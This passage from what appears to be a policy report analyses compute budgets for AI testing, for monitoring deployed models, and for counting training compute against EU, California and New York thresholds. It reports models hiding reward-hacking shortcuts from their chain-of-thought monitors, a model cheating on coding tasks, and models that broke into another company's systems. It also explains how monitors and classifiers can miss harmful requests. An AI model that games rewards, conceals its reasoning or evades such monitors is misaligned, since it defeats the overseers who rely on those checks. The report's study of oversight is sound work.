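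In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced closer access for some outside assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October, says that six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Such assessors could compare how much computing a company uses in its safety tests with how much its own researchers use every day, if the agreed scope includes the usage records and enough chips to repeat the tests.

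### Whether worst-case budgets exaggerate the risk

One objection to testing models at very large budgets is that hardly anyone would pay to use them that way. Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents rarely succeed at a task while costing more than a person would, because they can usually either do it more cheaply or not do it at all.

METR (2026) tested a related idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It used interviews with contributors and other estimates to put the human cost of each 1 per cent improvement at very roughly $2,500. It then let six agents work on the same problem. After spending more than $10,000, METR estimated that the agents were better value than people only up to a budget of between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs.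 The strongest models in the test, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, are no longer the best available.

The objection is sound for ordinary use, but a large token budget isn't always expensive. At $2 per million tokens, 100 million tokens cost $200. An expert at $150 an hour would charge $3,000 for the 20 hours The Last Ones takes, so ten attempts with 100 million tokens each would cost less. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

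Attackers may also spend more per task than customers do. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) points out that someone who needs good results on only a few tasks, such as finding information about biological weapons, can afford to spend heavily on each. Such a person may not be able to hire an expert at any price.

Costs also fall quickly. If the cost of a fixed capability falls five- to tenfold a year, a run that costs $128 today will cost between $13 and $26 in a year. An overseer can therefore use an expensive test to see early what ordinary users will soon be able to afford, but not to predict the state of safeguards, which may improve over the same period.

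A tester can serve both purposes by publishing the whole curve and marking on it what each kind of user would spend. In the worked example, a customer who pays $8 for one attempt succeeds one time in five. An attacker who spends $128 succeeds three times in five with one long run, and almost always with sixteen short ones if the attacker can easily tell which of them worked.

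## Budgeting for the monitoring of a deployed model

Most testing happens before a model is released, but monitoring continues for as long as people use it. A monitor is usually a second AI model that reads the main model's inputs and outputs and flags signs of misuse or of unwanted behaviour by the main model. It adds to the cost of every request it reads, so an operator can budget for it as part of serving the model.

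### What a monitor adds to each request

A monitor processes a lot of text but generates very little, sometimes only a score. This makes it cheap to run for its size, because processing input in parallel costs less than generating output. Developers commonly charge five times as much per token for output as for input.

Suppose the main model reads I tokens and writes O tokens, and the monitor's price per token is a fraction r of the main model's. The main model's bill is equivalent to I + 5O input tokens. The monitor reads everything at the input rate, so

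added share = r × (I + O) ÷ (I + 5O)

A monitor priced at a tenth of the main model's rate per token adds 6.9 per cent to the cost of a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and 3.6 per cent to the cost of the question about the contract, which has 4,000 input tokens and 3,300 output tokens. If prices are proportional to active parameters, the monitor would add 10 per cent to the FLOP in both cases, because the 2N rule gives the same FLOP for reading a token as for writing one.

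In a hypothetical example, a service handles a million requests a day, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Its main model costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A small monitor, which costs a tenth as much per token, reads every request and writes a 20-token verdict. A large monitor, which costs the same per token as the main model, reads a random 2 per cent of requests and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each.

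| | Requests per day | Cost of each | Cost per day | Share of the main model's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 1,000,000 | 13 cents | $130,000 | |
| Small monitor | 1,000,000 | 0.91 cents | $9,100 | 7.0% |
| Large monitor | 20,000 | 14 cents | $2,800 | 2.2% |
| Both monitors | | | $11,900 | 9.2% |

Each check by the large monitor costs more than the request itself, because the monitor reads both the input and the reply, then writes as much as the reply contains. Using it on every request would more than double the bill.

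A 2 per cent sample is poor protection against a single dangerous request, which it will miss 98 times in 100. Someone who sends 35 such requests has about an even chance of appearing in the sample, and someone who sends 149 has about a 95 per cent chance. The sample is better for measuring what the small monitor misses. If the large monitor finds 10 harmful requests in a day's sample that the small one passed, the small one is probably passing around 500 a day across the whole service.

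### Published figures for safety classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed monitoring costs. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to check the input and output of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet for help with chemical weapons. With these classifiers, Sonnet blocked 95 per cent of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 14 per cent without them. The classifiers added an estimated 23.7 per cent to the cost of inference. The researchers calculated this figure by applying costs per token to a random sample of real queries and assuming efficient caching.

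A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the cost in stages:

| Design | Cost relative to the first design | Serious weaknesses found per million attack queries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 19 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 9 |
| A smaller classifier first, then a larger one for about 10% of traffic | 27.8% | 9 |
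| A probe first, then a classifier for about 5.5% of traffic | 3.5% | 5 |

The last design was the cheapest and had the lowest rate of weaknesses. But testers found only one weakness in 198,000 attempts, which is too few to show that it is safer than the third design.

The cost of a two-stage system is the cost of the first stage plus the share of traffic it passes on times the cost of the second. In the third design, the first classifier costs about a third as much as the second, so the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the larger classifier would cost on all traffic. The first stage accounts for 77 per cent of that, so any large further saving had to come from there. (The third design was 5.4 times cheaper than the second, but a newer classifier model alone gave a threefold saving.)

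The final design starts with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the main model has already computed while generating text. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes 377,000 FLOP per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes 8 billion FLOP per token, about 21,000 times as much. Because the first stage needs almost no extra compute, the total falls to 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the reduction they report.

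Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the cost of its final classifier system at roughly 1 per cent of the cost of serving Claude Opus 4.0. The same system would add a larger percentage to the cost of serving a cheaper model. Anthropic has also tested detectors that reuse the main model's calculations and add only one layer's worth of compute, with little loss of accuracy.

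Only someone with access to the model's internal activations can run a probe, which rules out customers and most outside overseers. They have to pay for a separate monitor, and its cost can't be estimated from the 1 per cent figure.

False alarms add to the expense. The final system refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic, which would be 500 requests a day in the example above. Having a person review each one for five minutes would take about 42 hours of work a day. Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects, and Anthropic reported at launch that they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests at half the price per token, so the main harm from a false alarm was that the customer got a weaker answer.

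### How much delay monitoring adds

Sharma and colleagues required their system not to delay the first token and to let customers see the reply as the model writes it. Their output classifier updates its score with every token and stops the reply if the score passes a limit.

Checking the input should add little delay. A 4-billion-parameter classifier needs 64 trillion FLOP to read 8,000 tokens, which takes 0.06 seconds on an H100 at full speed and perhaps 0.1 seconds in practice. The operator can run the check while the main model reads the same input, so the customer may not notice the delay.

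The operator can hold back each batch of output tokens until the classifier has read it, or show the text immediately and cut it off if the classifier flags it. Holding back 50 tokens at a time delays a reply by about a second if the model writes 50 tokens per second. Showing text immediately can let harmful content through. In the 2025 tests, a software error let attackers receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, which made one attack at first appear to have defeated the whole system.

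A large monitor that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning at 50 tokens per second takes 20 seconds, which is too long to wait before every chat reply. OpenAI instead reviews its internal coding agents after they finish. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the agents' reasoning and tool use within 30 minutes of the end of a session and sends suspicious cases to people. This doesn't slow the agents down, but it can't stop an action during the session.

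### Long agent runs

A monitor has much more to read when an agent runs for a long time. In the token mix used earlier to price a test, 5 per cent of an agent's tokens are new and the rest are cached input. A 50-million-token run contains 2.5 million new tokens, or about 1.75 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 117 hours to read them. A monitor priced at $1 per million input tokens could read them all for $2.50.

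The cost depends on how often the monitor reads. At GPT-6 Astra's September prices, a million tokens of this mix cost $1.95. A monitor with the same prices would add:

- 50 cents, or 26 per cent, if it reads each new token once
- $1.58, or 81 per cent, if it checks after every step and rereads the history from its cache each time

For a monitor at a tenth of the price, the shares are 2.6 and 8.1 per cent. Both leave out whatever the monitor writes.

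Long runs also leave more time for checking. Anthropic describes a genomics project on which Mythos 5 worked largely on its own for more than a week. A monitor that takes ten minutes to read the latest steps can still catch a problem on the first day of such a run. The monitor can also use the cheapest, slowest service, or chips that would otherwise sit idle at night.

Some steps, such as deleting data or sending money, need to be checked before the agent takes them because they can be impossible to undo. Suppose an agent takes 400 steps in eight hours, 20 of them irreversible, and each check takes 5 seconds. Checking every step before the agent proceeds adds 33 minutes, while checking only the irreversible ones adds less than two.

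A single session may also look harmless when it is part of a harmful pattern. Anthropic retains data for 30 days partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. An operator that reads sessions together has to pay to read some of them more than once. Ansari (2026) also points out in *Beyond Training* that monitoring each query affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not.

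### Whether longer reasoning is easier to oversee than a bigger model

If a developer can reach the same capability with a bigger model or with longer reasoning, ease of oversight is another factor in the choice. Written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), helps a monitor a great deal. OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* reports that a monitor can detect cheating by o3-mini on coding tasks far more effectively when it reads the model's reasoning than when it reads only the actions and outputs. The monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than o3-mini, which suggests that a monitor need not be as capable as the model it watches.

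Guan and colleagues found in 2025 that longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor, which is partly why *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) ran seven models at high effort. If that holds, a smaller model at high effort should be easier to oversee than a larger one that gets the same score at low effort.

Most of the developer's added cost for the more readable option would come from generating output tokens. If the 13-cent request from the example above went to a smaller model with 3.2 times fewer active parameters, proportionally lower prices and 14 to 25 times as many output tokens, it would cost 25 to 42 cents. The cost of the small monitor would rise from 0.9 cents to between 2.2 and 3.3 cents. In total, the more readable option would cost 13 to 31 cents more per request, and the additional monitoring would account for about a tenth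 of that increase or less.

It is less clear that the money would buy better oversight. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that allowing longer responses during reinforcement learning made reasoning harder to monitor in most subjects, perhaps because the reasoning became diffuse and repetitive. This finding is about how developers train a model, not how customers set its effort, so it doesn't directly contradict Guan and colleagues. But it means a small model trained to reason at great length may lose some of the expected advantage. The paper also found reasoning less monitorable on harder tasks, where monitoring may matter most.

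How model size affects reliance on written steps depends on how hard the task is for the model. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) tested whether models follow changes to their written steps. On problems too long for any of the models to solve internally, the larger ones, up to 14 billion parameters, followed the changes more consistently. On short problems, a larger model may reach the answer regardless of its written steps, so they can be redundant. As models improve, they will presumably be able to solve more tasks internally.

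*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that better pretraining and some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also give a model more control over what it writes. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how well monitoring works, but the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

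This dispute already affects a commercial model. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) describes concern about a more efficient design that GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses, in which a model runs the same layers several times before writing a token. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist says the company is committed to keeping the reasoning interpretable.

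Astra's low token use on coding tasks could mean that it needs fewer steps or that more of its steps are hidden, and a token count can't distinguish the two. If its layers do repeat, the 2N rule also underestimates its compute. The monitorability tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which include an outside evaluation by AISI, are better evidence of monitorability than the length of the reasoning.

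Customers benefit less than developers do, because OpenAI hides its models' reasoning tokens and outside monitors see only a summary of the Claude 4.5 models' reasoning. A customer who pays for longer reasoning may therefore be paying for text that only the developer can check.

### When the reasoning leaves out what matters

Reading a model's reasoning works only if the model writes down what it is doing. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned that models sometimes don't. In October 2026, Google gave an example from a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good score without properly doing the task) had mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning.

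According to Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent over the run, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and the 26 per cent rise applies to their number:

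| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

A monitor that read only the reasoning would have recorded a fall of about 10 per cent, even though the actual number rose by a quarter.

Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not produce any model that Google sells, so the percentages may not carry over to a large run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as a reason Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

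Such mistakes have also affected deployed models. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8 per cent of the reasoning to the training reward and affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Avoiding this error may not be enough to keep a model's reasoning useful for monitoring. In the small experiments of *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, penalising mentions of a form of cheating in a model's answer also removed them from its reasoning.

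An operator with access to the reasoning can use the large monitor's 2 per cent sample to look for this problem. The monitor reads each sampled session twice, once with the reasoning and once with only the actions and results, which adds roughly another 2 per cent to the serving bill. If it finds a growing number of problems in the actions that don't appear in the reasoning, the operator should spend less of the budget on reading reasoning and more on checking the work.

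## Counting a model's training compute against a legal threshold

A developer's legal duties to test a model and report incidents can depend on how many operations it took to make that model. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California and New York. None of these jurisdictions counts the operations customers use when they run the model. Deciding what belongs in the total is hard because developers now use a lot of inference compute during training and often train one model on the output of another.

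### The laws in December 2026

The first compute threshold to take effect was American, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. President Trump revoked the order after taking office in January 2025. Frontier developers now have to deal with three other laws:

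| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test | None | Extra duties above $500 million a year | Extra duties above $500 million a year |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| First duty for a new model | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the line, or of learning that the model will reach it | Publish a report by the time of release | Publish a report by the time of release |
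| Internal use | Covered in some cases | Covered for large developers | Covered for large developers |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the rule. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

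The duty to notify can begin before training. Companies set aside computing for a large run in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start. A developer whose estimate falls below the 10²⁵ threshold must track the compute it uses and notify the Commission if the total reaches that threshold.

A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but pointing to safeguards is not enough to make that case. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

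The EU amended the Act in May 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems and dealt with problems such as missing technical standards. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers.

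Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10²⁵ threshold, but that as of April it had not committed to doing so. The Commission can change the number without a new Act, so a developer close to the threshold should check the current text of Article 51.

California's SB 53 has two tiers. Any company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, legislators raised the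 revenue threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns.

New York's RAISE Act is now close to California's law. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The original version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). The amendment adopted California's two tiers. It also cut the maximum fines by 90% (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

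New York's rules still differ from California's. New York requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). It also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days.

### What to include in the total

The Commission's general rule is to include "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". California's shorter definition covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). MultiState reports that New York's final version covers the same models.

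| Compute used for | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Include | Include |
| Learning from attempts in reinforcement learning | Include | Include |
| Generating those attempts | Probably include | Probably include |
| Writing private synthetic data, even if discarded | Include | Unclear |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Leave out | Unclear |
| Training a teacher model | Leave out | Probably leave out |
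| Training an earlier model whose parameters the new one builds on | Include | Include |
| The developer's own later training of the model | Include | Include |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Leave out | Unclear |

Entries marked "unclear" are items that California's definition does not name. They rarely matter for a model well below 10²⁶, but they could determine whether a model close to that threshold exceeds it.

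Reinforcement learning is the most important uncertain item in the EU column. The guidelines do not specify whether a developer should count the compute used to generate a model's practice attempts. The general rule suggests that it should, since the model could not learn without them. The rule on synthetic data also suggests this. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. Practice attempts are similar because they too are private text that a model writes for its own training. California names reinforcement learning without separating the attempts from the learning, so the natural reading includes both.

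A developer that leaves out the attempts can end up on the wrong side of the line. Suppose it pretrains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, has it write 10 trillion tokens of attempts, and trains it on the best tenth:

- pretraining: 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion = 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- generating the attempts: 2 × 50 billion × 10 trillion = 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- learning from the best tenth: 6 × 50 billion × 1 trillion = 0.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

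The total is 1.03 × 10²⁵, just above the EU line. Without the attempts it would be 9.3 × 10²⁴, just below.

No formula can reliably separate those two numbers, and the Commission accepts estimates that are within 30 per cent. A developer can calculate the operations from the model's design, as the 6ND rule does, or multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The guidelines give 6ND only for models that use all their parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, a developer should again count only the active parameters. Every operation counts the same whatever the number format, so training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers saves money without lowering the count.

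Later training by the same developer adds to the original total, even after release, because the Commission treats it as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the limit is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that model has 50 billion active parameters, the company would have to train it on about 13 trillion tokens to reach the limit, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

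The US states also seem to exclude companies that make small changes to someone else's model. The text on the New York State Senate website defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold. Lightly fine-tuning another developer's frontier model doesn't use that much. California's wording is nearly the same.

Inference compute can still affect a developer's duties after release. Under the EU's Code of Practice, Kwon and Casper explain, a developer has to update its report on a model when the model's capabilities change materially, and the code lists increased inference compute as an example. A developer that gives a released model more reasoning tokens may therefore have to update its report.

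### A worked count for an overtrained model

Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens, to make it cheap to serve. By the 6ND rule, its training compute is

6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is 20 per cent above the EU line and about an eighth of the California and New York threshold. At the DeepMind ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model of the same size would train on only 1 trillion tokens. The table compares these two models with a larger one that has the same training compute as the overtrained model:

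| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | FLOP per token served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per parameter | 50 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | 100 billion |
| Overtrained | 50 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 100 billion |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 316 billion | 6.3 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 632 billion |

Overtraining raises the training compute count fortyfold without making the model larger. The law therefore treats the overtrained model like the 316-billion-parameter one, even though the larger model takes six times as much arithmetic per token to run and would probably be more capable.

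The overtrained model would pass the 10²⁵ threshold after about 33 trillion tokens, five-sixths of the way through its training. But its developer would have to notify the Commission before the run begins, because the planned total exceeds the threshold. With a 30 per cent error either way, the true total could be between 8.4 × 10²⁴ and 1.56 × 10²⁵, but the developer still has to go by its best estimate.

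The developer can check its compute estimate against its chip records. The guidelines assume that an H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second and reaches half of that in training. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about 28 days to perform 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the records show that the same chips trained the model for 50 days, the developer has probably left something out of its estimate, or the chips ran more slowly than it assumed.

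A developer whose model is just above the 10²⁵ threshold has a better case for contesting the presumption than one whose model is far above it. The Commission says it will consider both how far a model exceeds the threshold and its test results when deciding whether the model is among the most advanced.

### A worked count for a distilled model

Distillation can have the opposite effect. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 500 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. This takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above all three thresholds. The developer then trains a student model with 20 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, 2 trillion of which the teacher generated.

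| Work | FLOP | In the student's EU count? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Having the teacher write 2 trillion tokens | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes, unless the text is public |
| Training the teacher | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | No |
| Student's total | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | |

The student's count is less than half of the EU threshold, although the developer used 34 times as much compute to train the teacher. If the developer published the teacher's text, the student's count would fall to 2.4 × 10²⁴.

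The exclusion covers training the teacher but not running it, and running it can use a lot of compute. If the developer kept only a quarter of the teacher's output, the teacher would have to generate 8 trillion tokens. That would take 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and bring the student's total to 1.04 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. In another form of distillation, the teacher processes the student's training text and outputs probabilities for each next token. Processing all 20 trillion tokens would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The guidelines don't mention this case, but their general rule seems to include it.

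The law-firm blog post *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says that a distilled model's count includes the original model's compute. But the guidelines' annex explicitly lets developers leave out compute used to train parent models in distillation, which seems to settle the question for a student model trained from scratch.

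The blog's reading makes more sense for a student that starts with some of the teacher's parameters, because the annex says to include the compute used to train any parameters a model inherits. The guidelines also treat a developer's later work on a pretrained model as part of the same model, and they don't say how different a distilled version must be to count as new. A developer that cuts a large model down and then distils the original into what remains should therefore expect to include the compute from the original training run.

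New York's original bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own computing cost more than $5 million, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Training the student in the example would cost about $2.7 million at $2 per H100-hour and half of peak speed, so the bill's coverage of it could have depended on whether the cost of generating the teacher's text counted too. The final version follows California's definition, so this clause was probably removed, but a developer relying on that should check the amended text.

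### Models that stay inside the company

Laws in California and New York both require large developers to address internal use in their risk frameworks, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must also review their risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively". A company could reasonably disagree with its regulator about whether 50 researchers testing a model for a month counts as extensive use.

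The public learns much less, because developers must publish the transparency reports only when they make a model available to a third party. Under New York's text, giving an outsider access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deploying it. A developer can therefore give a model to outside testers without first publishing a report.

The EU's position is less clear. The Act applies to general-purpose models that a developer places on the EU market, and its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. But under the Commission's guidelines, a developer can also place a model on the market by using it for internal processes that either are essential for providing a product or service to others or affect the rights of people in the EU.

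A model that runs a company's customer support systems would seem to meet this test. It is less clear whether a model that only helps researchers design the next model would. Kwon and Casper argue that the Act's research exemption shouldn't cover a model used to speed up commercial development, because the exemption applies only to systems built and used solely for scientific research. They also note that when a developer builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the Act treats the model as being on the market. This could cover many internal models, since most need tools and access to company systems to be useful.

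In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The model with the broadest confirmed role was one that OpenAI used only for internal research. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) uses the case to argue that companies can't assume their internal models are exempt from the Act.

Even where the laws cover internal use, regulators depend heavily on what companies tell them. The American summaries don't have to include the underlying test data. Kwon and Casper expect EU regulators to receive mainly a general description of how a company manages risk, because the detailed report on a model is due when the model goes on the market. If the Commission treats an internal model as on the market, the detailed report should be due as well.

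A company might train an internal model further every day and give it new tools every week. The EU code and the state laws largely let the developer decide when such changes are big enough to report, so many small changes could add up to a very different model before anyone outside the company learns of it.

### How many models are above the lines

The number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first in its data. It then projected how many there would be if investment and the number of new models followed one of three paths:

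| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Low projection | Middle projection | High projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| By 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The middle projection roughly doubles every year. These are forecasts from May 2025, so the first row is not a count of the models that exist today. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the EU's lower threshold in the following months.

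The number of models subject to legal duties could be higher or lower than Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI includes only publicly known models that it considers notable, for reasons such as wide use or record performance. This restriction matters little near the frontier but a great deal at lower levels of training compute. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely trained with more than 10²³ FLOP but considered only 156 of them notable.

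Epoch AI also counts each large training run once. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are one model in its projections, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The Commission groups a developer's later versions in much the same way, so this method fits the EU rules fairly well. A regulator that treated every released version as a separate model would count many more models.

Outside estimates of a single model's compute usually leave out some of the compute that counts under the law. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute and that published estimates typically cover only the final pretraining run. An outsider who counted only that run for the 30-trillion-token model described earlier would place it below the EU threshold, even though its developer would have to notify the Commission.

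## Judging whether training-compute thresholds still work

Measuring training compute accurately is useful only if the models with high training compute are still the ones that need watching. Longer reasoning when a model is used weakens that link, because it can make the model more capable without adding to its training compute.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a threshold as a first filter that picks out the models regulators should look at more closely. Regulators then use tests of those models to decide which safeguards each one needs. Training compute suits this job because it tends to rise with capability and is easy to calculate. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and the company that supplies the chips can check it without seeing the model. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold exempts small companies.

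Ability tests and user counts are better measures of risk, but they come too late to be the first filter, because nobody can test a model before it exists or count its users before release. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 defence of the thresholds, adds that without a filter, governments would have to demand expensive safety tests of every new model, which many start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford.

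Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining compute is out of date. They gave it because later training usually took about 1 per cent as much compute. But according to reports that Ord cites, xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it made Grok 4.

### Dangerous models missed, harmless ones caught

A training-compute threshold can let a dangerous model through or stop a harmless one. Raising the threshold makes the first error more likely and the second less likely.

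Training-compute thresholds have missed some capable models, the best known being DeepSeek-R1. Caparelli Piochi puts its training compute at about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold, yet it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give two more examples, o1-mini and o3-mini. Both were probably below 10²⁶ FLOP, and o3-mini equalled the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months. Missing capable models is weaker evidence against the thresholds than missing dangerous ones would be. Other models have since overtaken all three.

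The opposite error, covering too many models, grows every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. Raising the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would therefore only halve the number of models above it.

Falling computing costs make this worse. At $2 per H100-hour and half of peak speed, 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold, costs about $11 million, and 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $112 million. If computing becomes five times cheaper, the EU threshold will apply to a training run costing just over $2 million. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train, partly to avoid covering such inexpensive training runs.

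Heim and Koessler see reasons to move the threshold in both directions. It may need to be lowered because more efficient training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. It may need to be raised because cheaper chips let smaller companies train models that cross it, or because regulators may learn that models just above it are harmless. Transformer suggested raising it whenever a new generation of models proved safe. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability, which suggests that the newest generation would fail that test, although many older models above the EU threshold might pass.

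### The case against the filter

Criticism of training-compute thresholds began before reasoning models. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" two months before OpenAI released o1. The paper argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that thresholds assume people can predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

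*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a summary for policymakers from Cohere, the AI company where Hooker led research, gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which outperforms the much larger and older Falcon 180B thanks to better data and methods. The risk also depends on how people use a model, so one that summarises patients' notes can do more harm than a similar one that searches a historical archive. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's critique lacks nuance about what thresholds are supposed to do. A law can use compute to decide who must report and test without treating it as a measure of danger.

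In 2025, Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind described three problems with adding up training FLOP:

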